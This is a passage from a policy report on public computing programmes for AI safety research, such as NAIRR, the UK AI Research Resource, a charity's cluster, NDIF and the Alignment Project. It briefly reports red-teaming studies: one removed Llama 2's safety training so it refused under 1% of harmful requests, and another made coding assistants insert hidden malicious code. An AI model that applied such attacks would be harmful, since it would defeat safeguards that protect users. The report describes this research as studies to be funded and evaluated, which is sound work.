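| Application | 6 (46%) | 1 (12.5%) |

The two safety topics in the first round were the safety and security of language models, and tests of compressed language models. The University of Utah reports an allocation of 20,000 hours on the Delta supercomputer for the second. Compression makes models cheaper to run, so this work could count as capabilities research under a stricter definition of safety, but the team was checking whether compressed models remain reliable. The other work on trustworthy AI consisted of deepfake detection and three projects on privacy or data security. The single capabilities project, at NYU Tandon, aimed to improve AI vision models.

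The applications ranged widely. Virginia Tech (2024) describes a large model for studying lakes, and UConn Today's *AI Research on Arctic Permafrost Thaw Receives Support from NAIRR Pilot Program* (2024) describes one that maps thawing ground from satellite images. Other applications concerned mountain streams, farm pests and medical diagnosis. *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes work at Argonne National Laboratory on fast substitutes for large simulations.

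Agencies choose their examples for publicity, and "language model safety" may cover several projects, so the true shares could be quite different. Still, surprisingly many environmental scientists won time under a call that made safety the first priority and projects like theirs the second. Either there were too few strong safety proposals to fill the machines, or the agencies did not apply the priority strictly. A list of the rejected proposals would show which. A firmer rule would have increased safety's share at once if good safety proposals were rejected in favour of environmental ones, but if there were no more good safety proposals, it would have left machines idle or funded weak work.

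The pilot also had a broad purpose from the beginning, although its first call favoured safety. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), lists the pilot's initial areas as safe, secure and trustworthy AI and uses of AI in health care, the environment and infrastructure. The common account of a safety programme that later broadened is therefore too simple.

The eight later projects come from NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships", in which researchers work directly with a donor. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, lists those it selected with IBM in *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*. One is about interpreting models that handle both text and images. Five others would make AI systems faster, cheaper or more capable, for instance by compressing the memory that agents use or merging several code-writing models into one.

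This mix probably reflects the partner more than NAIRR as a whole, since IBM was offering a cloud platform, models and software tools. By contrast, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, describes a flagship project on privacy-preserving machine learning in *Two Years In*. The US Census data centres drew economists toward subjects that suited the centres' records, and donors' tools may have a similar influence here. A programme that relies on AI companies' donations may therefore lean toward problems those companies care about, even if no official intends it.

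NAIRR still supports safety research. Of the five projects NSF highlighted in 2026, two count as safety under the same rule. One, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether attackers could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and the other was the National Deep Inference Fabric. Two more applied AI to farm pests and cancer treatment. The fifth, KnotGym, measures how well AI systems tie and untie simulated knots. It counts as capabilities because it evaluates ordinary skill rather than danger.

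Safety's share of projects can also differ from its share of compute. If four safety projects receive 5,000 GPU-hours each and six other projects receive 20,000 each, safety has 40 per cent of the projects but only 14 per cent of the GPU-hours. Anyone who classifies NAIRR's full list should report both shares, after converting hours on different chips into a common unit.

### Stated priorities without reserved money

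NSF's grants from before the pilot provide a baseline. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists drew a random sample of 500 awards that NSF's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them by hand. Trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness, received about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI funding each year. Robustness averaged about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each.

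Six of the 13 first-round NAIRR topics fall into the safety or other trustworthy AI categories, a much larger share. Publicity could account for some of the gap. The rest is probably real, because the pilot told reviewers to favour such work, but the reviewers may have picked proposals from people who were already doing it.

In this sample, stating a priority also seems to have had little effect by itself. Federal AI strategies in 2016 and 2019 named trustworthiness as a goal, but the share of NSF's AI funding that went to it showed no clear trend over the five years. Many of the 500 sampled awards did not concern AI, so the yearly estimates rest on few grants and could miss a modest rise, though not a large one. Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI.

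Privacy research was the exception, growing from under 1 per cent of the funding to more than 6 per cent. The Federation could not explain the increase, which shows that a topic can grow fast in an open grant system without an evident plan.

The Federation counted university computing clusters as capabilities spending because they help AI research in general. By that rule, NAIRR is also a capabilities programme, regardless of the topics in its first call. This classification is too harsh if safety projects use a larger share of NAIRR than of other AI compute, but the pilot's published totals do not include the share used by safety projects.

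### The UK's turn toward national priorities

The UK has concentrated its AI Research Resource in two machines. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) describes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government has committed more than £350 million to the pair by 2030.

Researchers and companies can apply through three routes without choosing from a list of topics. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small companies up to 20,000, both for up to three months. Larger research partnerships can get between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours for six months.

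In July 2025 the government announced a more directive approach to allocating public compute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) criticises the previous approach as slow, fragmented and focused more on keeping machines busy than on results. The department promised to put "greater emphasis on shaping science", to support projects that match national priorities, and to back a few large programmes rather than many small ones. It also plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, so the new approach will apply to far more computing time than the old one did.

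Part of the capacity now goes to calls on chosen scientific missions. The department's examples are engineering biology, nuclear fusion and other frontier physics, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The University of Cambridge's *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity* lists awards of 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours for the first such call, in November 2025. Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million chip-hours if every chip ran all year, so one award of the largest size would take about 2 per cent of its annual capacity.

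That award is also nearly seven times the maximum a research partnership can request through the open routes. A machine-learning group that wants a million GPU-hours therefore has a strong reason to find a problem in biology or materials. Some groups will have wanted to do this anyway, but the call could steer others toward applications and away from both safety and general capabilities.

AI safety is not among the department's examples of scientific missions, but the roadmap guarantees computing time to the government's AI Security Institute. It makes the same guarantee to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies and aims to speed up AI development. The effect on the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research will depend on how much time each body gets and how well it uses that time. University safety researchers without a link to the institute must compete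 through the general routes unless their work fits a scientific mission.

The department could judge the new policy by comparing researchers whose earlier work fell just inside a call's theme with those whose work fell just outside it. If those inside had already been planning the same projects, the calls changed who got the compute but not what anyone studied.

### How politics changes the direction

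NAIRR's official purpose shifted after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. NSF had launched it under an order from Biden and described it as supporting responsible and trustworthy AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in AI-enabled science, and Kelley reports that it tasked NAIRR with building more partnerships between government and business. By May 2026 the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026) listed four goals for the programme, of which the first was faster AI-powered discovery and the last was interpretability, security and trust.

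The themes of NAIRR's calls moved in the same direction. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page lists cancer treatment, farming, water and power systems, advanced manufacturing and climate among the themes of a later call. Safety may have stayed on the list, but it had to share top priority with fields that have far more researchers.

Larger sums went to AI for science outside NAIRR. Allen and Taufer note that the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for such research in March 2026, with the first deadline about six weeks later. NSF has also put $75 million into open AI models for scientists, alongside $77 million from Nvidia. This could unintentionally help safety research, because a project meant to speed up biology may also give interpretability researchers better open models to study.

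Deepfake detection had a sharper reversal, going from an official priority to a risky topic within a year. In May 2024 the Department of Energy listed it first among the "critical AI priorities" that the new NAIRR projects would address. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Kelley reports that some of the cancelled grants concerned deepfake detection.

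The cancelled awards were research grants, not NAIRR allocations, but a team needs both, because GPU-hours are of little use to a researcher who can no longer pay the student running the experiments. The cancellations may also have discouraged researchers who lost no funding from choosing subjects whose grants the next government might cancel. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI safety, where enthusiasm was rising for other reasons.

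NAIRR survived even though the Trump administration wanted to shrink NSF, the agency that runs it. NSF promised in its 2026 budget request to continue the pilot. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* shows that the president requested $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, Congress provided $8.75 billion, and the president then requested about $4 billion for 2027. A general computing service is easy to defend in budget disputes because each administration can describe it as serving its own aims. Biden's officials could point to trustworthy AI, and Trump's to scientific discovery and competition with other countries.

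This flexibility protects the machines but not any particular use of them. The US nanotechnology programme's specialised safety agencies had a clear purpose but were easy to cut. Supporters of AI safety research therefore face a trade-off between a broad programme that lasts and a dedicated one that keeps its purpose but is easier to cut. A legal minimum preserved ethics research in the genome programme for decades, but NAIRR has had no such protection. As of September 2025, Congress had not authorised the full-scale version, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. Congress Docket describes a Senate bill that would establish NAIRR within NSF by law.

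British priorities may last no longer. The government's website now labels the compute roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. Its successors can keep the missions or replace them. If they replace them, a research group that spent a year preparing for one of the calls would lose that work.

### Open competition or priorities

The usual argument for open competition is that scientists know more than officials about which ideas are promising. DARPA's planners, for example, were wrong by decades about when a robotic vehicle would work. Peer reviewers make mistakes too, but many small awards don't all depend on the same forecast.

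Allen and Taufer raise a broader worry about national priorities. If researchers think only a few large themes will attract money, universities may hire staff, buy equipment and design courses around those themes. Unfashionable subjects would then lose people as well as grants, and would be hard to revive. Allen and Taufer present this as a question to investigate and don't claim to have measured it. They add that large funding calls with short deadlines favour universities that already have teams and administrators in place.

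AI safety was such a small subject in 2019 that a government choosing priorities that year would probably have left it out. Even people who now want safety to be a priority therefore have a good reason to keep some computing time open to any topic.

However, open competition has biases of its own. US universities with the most research activity accounted for about 71 per cent of the users of NSF's national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. The UK's older system rewarded projects that kept its machines full, which suits long simulations better than the short, irregular experiments common in interpretability. Reviewers with 50 sound proposals and room for 35 must also judge importance, because they can't decide on scientific merit alone whether a better map of permafrost is worth more than a test of hidden flaws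 in coding assistants.

The strongest reason to set priorities for awards is that open competition tends to reproduce the existing mix of research. Suppose 1,000 teams, 50 of which work on AI safety, apply for 300 awards, and all the proposals are equally good. Safety teams can expect to win about 15 awards, or 5 per cent, the same as their share of applicants. The programme increases the amount of safety research but not its share of the total.

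Now suppose the government reserves 15 per cent of the awards for safety. The 50 safety teams compete for 45 places, so 90 per cent of them win, compared with about 27 per cent of other teams. In the first year, the extra awards go to safety teams that would otherwise have missed out. This helps if those teams were short of compute, but no team has switched to safety research.

Any steering happens in later years, when other researchers notice that safety proposals have better odds. Some will move into safety research, and others will relabel their existing work as safety. The reservation works as intended only if reviewers can tell these two groups apart and the money lasts long enough for a newcomer to learn the subject. NAIRR's first call was poorly designed to meet either condition because its theme was broad and its projects lasted six months. The British mission calls offer enough compute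 to tempt researchers to move, but into biology, physics and materials rather than safety.

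## Results of facilities and grants reserved for safety research

On a general-purpose machine, safety projects compete for computing time with projects that map permafrost or simulate new materials. Three programmes remove most of that competition. The Center for AI Safety, a US charity, lends GPUs only for safety research. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US government funds, lets scientists examine the inside of large open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a grant competition called the Alignment Project, which offered computing time as well as money.

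There was plenty of demand for all three. It is much less clear how much safety research they added, because their published results mostly describe the people they supported.

### A charity's free cluster

The charity opened its cluster in February 2023. By that November, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023), about 200 people were using it for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports 77 new papers in 2024, for a total of 109, as well as about 350 researchers and more than 4,000 citations.

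The size of the cluster puts a limit on how much computing each paper could have used. The Center for AI Safety listed 256 A100 GPUs in September 2025. If it had the same number throughout 2024, the sum is:

256 GPUs × 8,760 hours ÷ 77 papers = about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper

The true average must be lower if the 77 papers used only computing time from 2024, because no cluster runs at full capacity all year and some hours went to projects that produced no paper. But some of the papers surely also used time from 2023. Dividing all the hours since the cluster opened by all 109 papers gives a ceiling of about 39,000 GPU-hours per paper. The charity has elsewhere said the cluster has 80 GPUs, which would lower the 2024 figure to about 9,100.

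For comparison, four GPUs running continuously for the length of a typical foundation-model project would use about 11,800 GPU-hours, so the charity's users probably worked at an ordinary academic scale or a few times above it. Some needed far less. One project spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, after which the model refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmful instructions. Most university groups could have paid that without a charity's help.

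The count of 77 papers doesn't show how much research happened only because of the charity's cluster, since some of the papers would have appeared anyway using another provider's compute. The cluster's users include professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, who can apply for compute elsewhere. David Bau, who directs NDIF, appears on at least five of the listed projects. The cluster also supported a paper on whether compressed language models remain trustworthy, and NAIRR gave a University of Utah team computing time to study much the same question.

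The charity asked its users about this in 2023. Of the laboratories that responded, 70 per cent said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the rest said it had significantly sped up their work. These answers are better evidence than a count of papers, but people who receive something free have a reason to praise it. The first answer also covers projects that would have gone ahead on a smaller scale. A team that tested 30 models with the cluster, and could have paid to test ten without it, would truthfully give that answer even though it would have studied the same question either way.

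The charity defines safety broadly. It points applicants to its own research agenda and course, but considers other topics if applicants can justify the effect on safety. It has supported projects that most people would call safety research, such as attacks that bypass chatbots' safeguards and a test for lying. It has also supported projects that apply machine learning to computer security, such as methods for detecting Android malware and flaws in ordinary software. Another project found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't work out that B is A, which could help capabilities researchers at least as much as safety researchers.

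In 2024 the charity's own researchers argued that scores on most tests of language models, including many safety tests, rise with general ability and training compute. Work that improves such a score may therefore be capabilities research, and a programme that counts it as safety research will overstate its effect on the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research.

By September 2025, the cluster was accepting new outside applications only from researchers who already held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This saves the charity that runs the cluster much of the work of screening, and the researchers it admits have money for salaries as well as free GPUs. But they have already committed to a safety project, so the compute can no longer attract them to the field and can only make their projects larger or faster.

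### How NDIF shares a model

In most interpretability experiments, a researcher runs text through a model, reads or changes numbers partway through the calculation, and sees what happens to the output. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, raising the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model makes it write "lie" where it would have written "truth".

On an ordinary supercomputer, the researcher would reserve GPUs, load a copy of the model and insert the experiment into the model's code. NDIF keeps the model running and has researchers send it only the experiment:

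1. The researcher writes the experiment with NNsight, free software that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks.
2. NNsight records the experiment as a graph, which is a set of operations with links to the points where they read a number from the model or write one back.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, whose server passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of the parameters and receives the whole graph.
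4. The GPUs run the model with the researcher's operations inserted, and NDIF returns only the numbers that the researcher asked to save.

The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can't use a number to change an earlier step in the calculation that produced it. Otherwise NNsight allows nearly everything researchers could do on their own machines. They can develop an experiment on a small model locally, then run the same code on a large one remotely.

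Sharing a server cuts costs because researchers spend most of their time reading results and revising code, which leaves a reserved server idle. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B need about 810 gigabytes of memory, most of the capacity of a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. If ten researchers each need half an hour of calculation on the same day and each reserves a server for 24 hours, they reserve 1,920 GPU-hours in total. Sharing one server would use 192 GPU-hours, and that server would be busy for only five hours of the day.

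Petals, an older approach, also shares GPUs, but it does so by linking machines that belong to many different people. Each time an experiment intervenes in the model, Petals has to send intermediate results over the internet to the researcher and back. NDIF avoids most of this traffic by running the experiment where the model is hosted.

The saving depends on researchers wanting the same models. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200s and six with four older A40s each, or 32 GPUs in all. As of June 2026, the largest models NDIF hosted were Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold both models at once, so users of one may have to wait while NDIF unloads the other.

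The same design makes the service a poor tool for building stronger models. All users share one copy of the model's parameters, so none of them can permanently retrain it. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes jobs as short as a fraction of a second, while training a large model takes exclusive use of many GPUs for weeks. NNsight does allow small training runs, such as fitting an add-on that reads a model's internal activity, but these are far smaller than the runs needed to train a competitive model.

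### What researchers have done with NDIF

NDIF began with a $9 million NSF grant to Northeastern University. Its front page does not list the number of users. The closest figure is the 1,200 members of its online chat group, which is also open to beginners who have not yet finished an experiment.

NDIF reports more than 110 published papers for NDIF and NNsight together on its front page, and lists 32 under the heading "Research Using NDIF". NNsight also runs on researchers' own hardware, so many of the 110 papers may not have involved the shared machines at all. The grant works out to about $82,000 per paper on the larger count and $281,000 on the smaller. Neither figure is the true cost of a paper, because the grant also paid for developing the software and training new users, and the figures leave out the cost of the Illinois supercomputing centre that provides the GPUs.

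The software may matter more than the GPUs. If most of the 110 papers used NNsight on local machines, much of NDIF's effect has come from making experiments easier to write. That would fit the evidence that interpretability researchers lack engineering help as well as compute. A government can also supply software to any number of people for the same price.

NDIF lets researchers study much larger models than most interpretability papers have used. But Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so both are far behind the best open-weight models of late 2026. A safety researcher who wants to know how the newest models behave would still have to wait for NDIF to host one, and its single H200 server may not have room.

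Access to NDIF is easy by the standards of public computing. Anyone in research or education can create a free account if they or a collaborator have a US affiliation. NDIF does not require users to show that their work concerns safety, and some of it doesn't. *NDIF*, an abstract written for neuroscientists, lists findings on how models represent concepts in several languages and how they process sentences. Such work may later help safety researchers by showing how models work in general, but not every NDIF paper should count as safety research.

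This breadth may also have helped NDIF survive a change of government, as NAIRR did. When NSF announced the grant, its programme director linked NDIF to President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Trump revoked the order in 2025, but NSF was still promoting NDIF in 2026.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The UK's Alignment Project gave researchers money as well as compute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the £15 million fund in July 2025. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private investment for companies. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy about 2.7 million hours, slightly more than the charity's 256 GPUs could supply in a year.

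UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which came from only eight countries. New partners had by then raised the total funding to £27 million, so the average award was about £450,000.

The official definition of alignment research was fairly narrow. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* specifies work on either preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, or designing systems that don't try. Applicants could propose work on privacy, software security or policy if they linked it to these risks.

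Officials wanted people from outside the field to apply, but the funding rules made this difficult. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes researchers who are only beginning to explore alignment. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) excludes training costs from the funding, on the grounds that teams should already have the necessary skills, and warns that applicants without relevant experience are less likely to succeed. Projects would normally start about two weeks after both sides signed the agreement, although applicants could ask for time to recruit. The fund therefore would not cover much of a newcomer's cost of moving into the field.

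Some established scientists from other fields won grants anyway. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They seem to be moving into alignment without abandoning their expertise, which makes the switch easier. It also makes it hard to judge how much their research has changed, because they may be applying the same mathematics to a new example.

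Another award shows how difficult it is to keep capabilities research out of even a fund reserved for safety. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make the outcome more predictable, which could help developers avoid dangerous models. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which is a standard aim of capabilities research. If the method works, AI companies may adopt it for its speed, and it could end up advancing either safety or capabilities more.

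### What the rejected applications show

The Alignment Project turned down about 740 applications. Some good ones were probably among them, because the published timetable allowed about a week between the deadline and the shortlist, which is little time to assess 800 proposals. But the number of rejections can't be used as a count of good projects that lacked money, because applying took little effort. The first stage asked for short statements of the problem, the timetable and the budget.

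A more useful estimate comes from UK AISI's chief scientist, Irving (2025), who said in November 2025 that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. Added to the original £15 million, that makes £28–32 million, or about £300,000 per project. The partners then found another £12 million, but UK AISI funded only 60 projects. The funded projects evidently cost more than £300,000 on average, and expert reviewers may have found weaknesses in some of the other applications.

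The 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out are therefore a reasonable upper limit on the unmet demand for strong projects. At the average award, they would have cost about £18 million, which is a large sum for the field but a small one for a government. NAIRR's first call left open whether there are enough good safety proposals to fill a dedicated programme, but by 2025 there were at least 60 worldwide on alignment alone, and probably closer to 100.

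The number of applications doesn't show how much of this demand was for compute. UK AISI could find out by adding up the itemised budgets that shortlisted applicants had to submit. If they asked mostly for salaries, free GPU-hours would not have made up for the shortage of grant money. These totals would be more reliable than a survey asking researchers whether they want more compute, because applicants had to justify each request. UK AISI could publish them without revealing anyone's proposal.

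### Company money and independence

The fund's backers include public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia, several charities, and four companies with a large stake in AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, enough to pay for 12 of the 60 projects at the average award.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection and only increases the number of vetted projects funded. UK AISI had already reviewed the applications when OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, which supports this claim. However, the fund's guidance lets each backer score applications by its own criteria, so a backer could steer its own money toward projects it prefers, even if it cannot block the others.

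Funders could also influence what researchers publish. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on who funded the project. Projects with private investors might face additional limits to protect commercial information. Grant recipients own their discoveries, but the Alignment Project receives a free licence that it can pass on to others.

How much this matters depends on the research. A mathematician proving a theorem about oversight has little reason to worry about displeasing OpenAI, but a team testing whether the company's models deceive their users has more, especially if it needs permission to use the models and hopes for another grant. The Alignment Project leans toward work like the mathematician's, with awards in mathematics, learning theory and economics. OpenAI also argues that outsiders should concentrate on conceptual and exploratory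 ideas, while companies do the work that needs leading models and large amounts of compute. That division of labour is sensible for inventing alignment methods but would be bad for evaluation, because it would leave companies to test their own models.

Public money is therefore most valuable for projects that criticise the companies or test their products. UK AISI could assign company contributions to theoretical work and pay for evaluations from public funds. Publishing which funder paid for each project would let outsiders check that the money was divided this way.

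### A second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI gave no reason. In the meantime, it had lost some of its alignment researchers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes how researchers from its alignment team joined members of Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the grant as $108 million guaranteed and $52 million dependent on hiring and compute needs. The full amount is more than four times the Alignment Project's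 £27 million.

Alignment research as a whole may have gained from this, since Resolution has far more money and plans to give a little of it to other groups. But the postponement hurt anyone who had planned around the public fund. UK AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. Someone who spent the spring of 2026 learning about alignment to prepare a better proposal then could not submit it. Such researchers may be slower to respond to the institute's next call.

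### Computing time for the institute's own staff

A government can also do safety research itself, as the UK does with the computing time it guarantees to UK AISI. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, so it can use the time without having to persuade academics to change topic.

Even a modest share of Isambard-AI would be large for this field. Five per cent of its yearly capacity is about 2.4 million chip-hours, roughly what the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs could supply in a year. The guarantee adds research only if the institute would otherwise have gone without that computing time, because a government body can also rent GPUs from a cloud company. The guarantee's main benefit may be speed, since staff who have to test a model before its release can't wait for a quarterly allocation.

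Guaranteed compute time for the institute does little for evaluators outside government. Some people will distrust a government's judgment of a company it hopes will invest in the country, so independent groups need compute too. The institute could lend them its unused time, provided it doesn't choose only groups that agree with it.

### Finding a comparison group

The three programmes admit people in such different ways that the same test would not suit them all.

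| | Center for AI Safety cluster | NDIF | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | GPU time and technical help | Use of hosted models | Grants, cloud credits and advice |
| Who gets in | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences safety grant | Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator | Winners of an international competition |
| What counts as safety | A broad agenda that includes security | No rule, but the tool suits interpretability | Preventing AI systems from taking or attempting dangerous actions |
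| Results so far | 109 papers by the end of 2024 | 32 papers, or over 110 with NNsight included | 60 projects funded |
| Best comparison group | Researchers who applied just after the charity restricted access | Interpretability researchers with no US connection | Shortlisted applicants who missed out |

Researchers who applied just before the charity changed its rules got access to the cluster, while similar researchers who applied just after did not. The two groups may differ only in when they applied. If they went on to publish much the same safety research, the cluster mostly saved the first group money and added little research.

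NDIF rejects almost nobody who meets its basic conditions, so an evaluator would have to rely on the rule that limits access to US researchers. The evaluator could compare the size of the models that interpretability researchers studied before and after NDIF opened, in the US and elsewhere. If the service worked, the sizes should rise faster in the US. Making the same comparison for papers on attacking models, which need no access to the models' internals, would help to show whether US researchers were just getting more funding. The comparison would probably understate NDIF's effect, because researchers outside the US can run NNsight on their own machines and use the service through American collaborators.

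### A test using rejected applicants

The Alignment Project offers the best opportunity to compare funded and unfunded teams, because it has a list of 41 teams that reached the final stage but received no grant. The late donations make the comparison fairer. At the average award, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so roughly 27 were funded only because new backers added money. If UK AISI kept the reviewers' scores, an evaluator could compare those 27 with the highest-scoring teams that missed out. The comparison would be less fair if the new backers had chosen projects they preferred.

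The evaluator would need to find out what each team did next, as in this invented example.

| What the team did within three years | 20 teams that narrowly won | 20 teams that narrowly lost |
|---|---|---|
| The safety project it proposed | 16 | 9 |
| A different safety project | 2 | 6 |
| No safety project | 2 | 5 |

The funder's annual report would list 16 completed projects, but nine of the losing teams also completed theirs, so the grants added only about seven. The grants had a smaller effect on whether teams stayed in safety research. Eighteen of the winning teams did some safety research, but so did 15 of the losing teams, so the programme kept about three teams in the field that would otherwise have left it.

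The smallest effect, on whether teams stay in safety research, is also the hardest to detect. If 90 per cent of winning teams stayed against 75 per cent of losing teams, an evaluator would need about 100 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. About 26 of each would be enough if 80 per cent of winners completed their projects against 45 per cent of losers. The Alignment Project is too small for the 100-team comparison, so funders would have to pool their records. NAIRR could contribute records on the roughly 15 teams that missed out in its first round.

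Rejected teams may also have found money elsewhere. A charity, for example, may have been able to fund some of their projects only because the Alignment Project was already supporting the winners. In that case, the rejected teams would appear not to have needed public money, and comparing them with the winners would understate what the programme added to the field. The evaluator should therefore find out who paid for each project.

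The comparison would measure the combined effect of money, advice and compute. To isolate the effect of compute, the institute could offer extra cloud credits to a randomly chosen half of the winners and see whether they ran different experiments from the other half. It could also draw lots among proposals that reviewers consider equally good, which would remove the worry that winners were better to begin with.

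The Alignment Project currently requires a final report from winners and nothing from other applicants. Adding a line to the application form that asks permission to follow up would take almost no effort. The same line would be even more useful for the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. UK AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to that fund to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to say their project meets this condition, and the only way to check is to see what rejected applicants do.

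## Estimates of how far public compute could shift the balance

A programme can't add more research than its machines can run, even if none of that research would have happened without public computing time. Outsiders can estimate this limit because governments publish how many chips they have, and the largest AI companies now disclose enough for a rough comparison.

### One twentieth of a supercomputer

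If the UK reserved 5 per cent of Isambard-AI for safety research, it would provide the equivalent of 272 chips running all year. That is about 2.4 million chip-hours, slightly more than the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs could supply. Isambard-AI's chips are also a generation newer and can do about three times as many calculations per second in typical AI training, so the reserved share would provide more computing capacity than three clusters like the Center's.

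The charity's cluster had at most about 29,000 GPU-hours for each paper in 2024, and a typical foundation-model project would need about 11,800. At those rates, the 2.4 million chip-hours from a twentieth of one British machine would support between 80 and 200 papers a year, even without allowing for its faster chips. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the 744 safety papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2025.

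Isambard-AI has a very small fraction of a leading company's compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each Isambard-AI chip does about as much as an H100, so the two chip counts can be compared directly.

| Measure of 2.4 million chip-hours | Result |
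|---|---|
| Papers they could support | about 80 to 200 |
| Academics who could use eight GPUs all year instead of four | 68 |
| Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | about $6 million |
| Share of OpenAI's yearly compute | about 0.016% |
| Time OpenAI's chips would need to supply them | about 84 minutes |

The estimates differ so much because academics design papers to fit the compute they can get, while companies spend most of their compute on training and running models far too large for any university. A study counts as one paper whether it used four GPUs or a thousand. The number of papers is a reasonable guide to how much safety research a programme could add. Company compute is the better comparison for the relative pace of safety and capabilities research, because most capabilities research at the frontier happens inside companies.

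The company figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it is hard to separate the chips Google and Meta use for frontier AI from those that run businesses such as advertising. But a twofold error in OpenAI's total would only change the 84 minutes to 42 minutes or nearly three hours.

### Public spending and company spending

The gap in spending is just as wide. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, You reports, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the current rate, Anthropic spends as much in a little over four days as the UK has committed to its two research machines by 2030.

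The UK plans to expand its research compute twentyfold by 2030, or about 1.8 times a year over five years. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate over the same five years, it would be 243 times as large, and the UK's compute relative to OpenAI's would fall to a twelfth of what it is now. Growth that fast may not last, but company growth would have to slow a great deal for a government just to keep its present position.

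Comparing a public safety programme with a company's total compute is a little unfair, since most company compute doesn't go to safety. A closer comparison is with what a company spends on safety compute alone. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and Gan cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If safety work took 6 per cent of that research compute all year, as it did in one week of July 2026, Anthropic would be spending about $1.4 billion a year on safety compute. The reserved share of Isambard-AI would be worth 0.4 per cent of this. The whole machine would be worth about 8 per cent if the UK gave all of it to safety researchers.

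The $1.4 billion estimate combines figures from different years and relies on Anthropic's best-effort labels for one week. Even if the true figure is a third as large, one company buys far more safety compute than any public programme has offered. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic has also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the total effort.

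If safety research is cheap to run, a modest public programme could still produce specific results. Two years of the reserved Isambard-AI share would be worth about $12 million, slightly more than the sum in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. The experts rated likely progress at 4.33 out of 5 for tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at 4.25 each for tests of cyber-attack skills and of deception, though only three or four people rated each area. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluation of dangerous abilities, where a result can matter to a regulator even if the field barely grows. However, some of the money would have to be spent on credits for closed models.

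### Gan's model of who should pay

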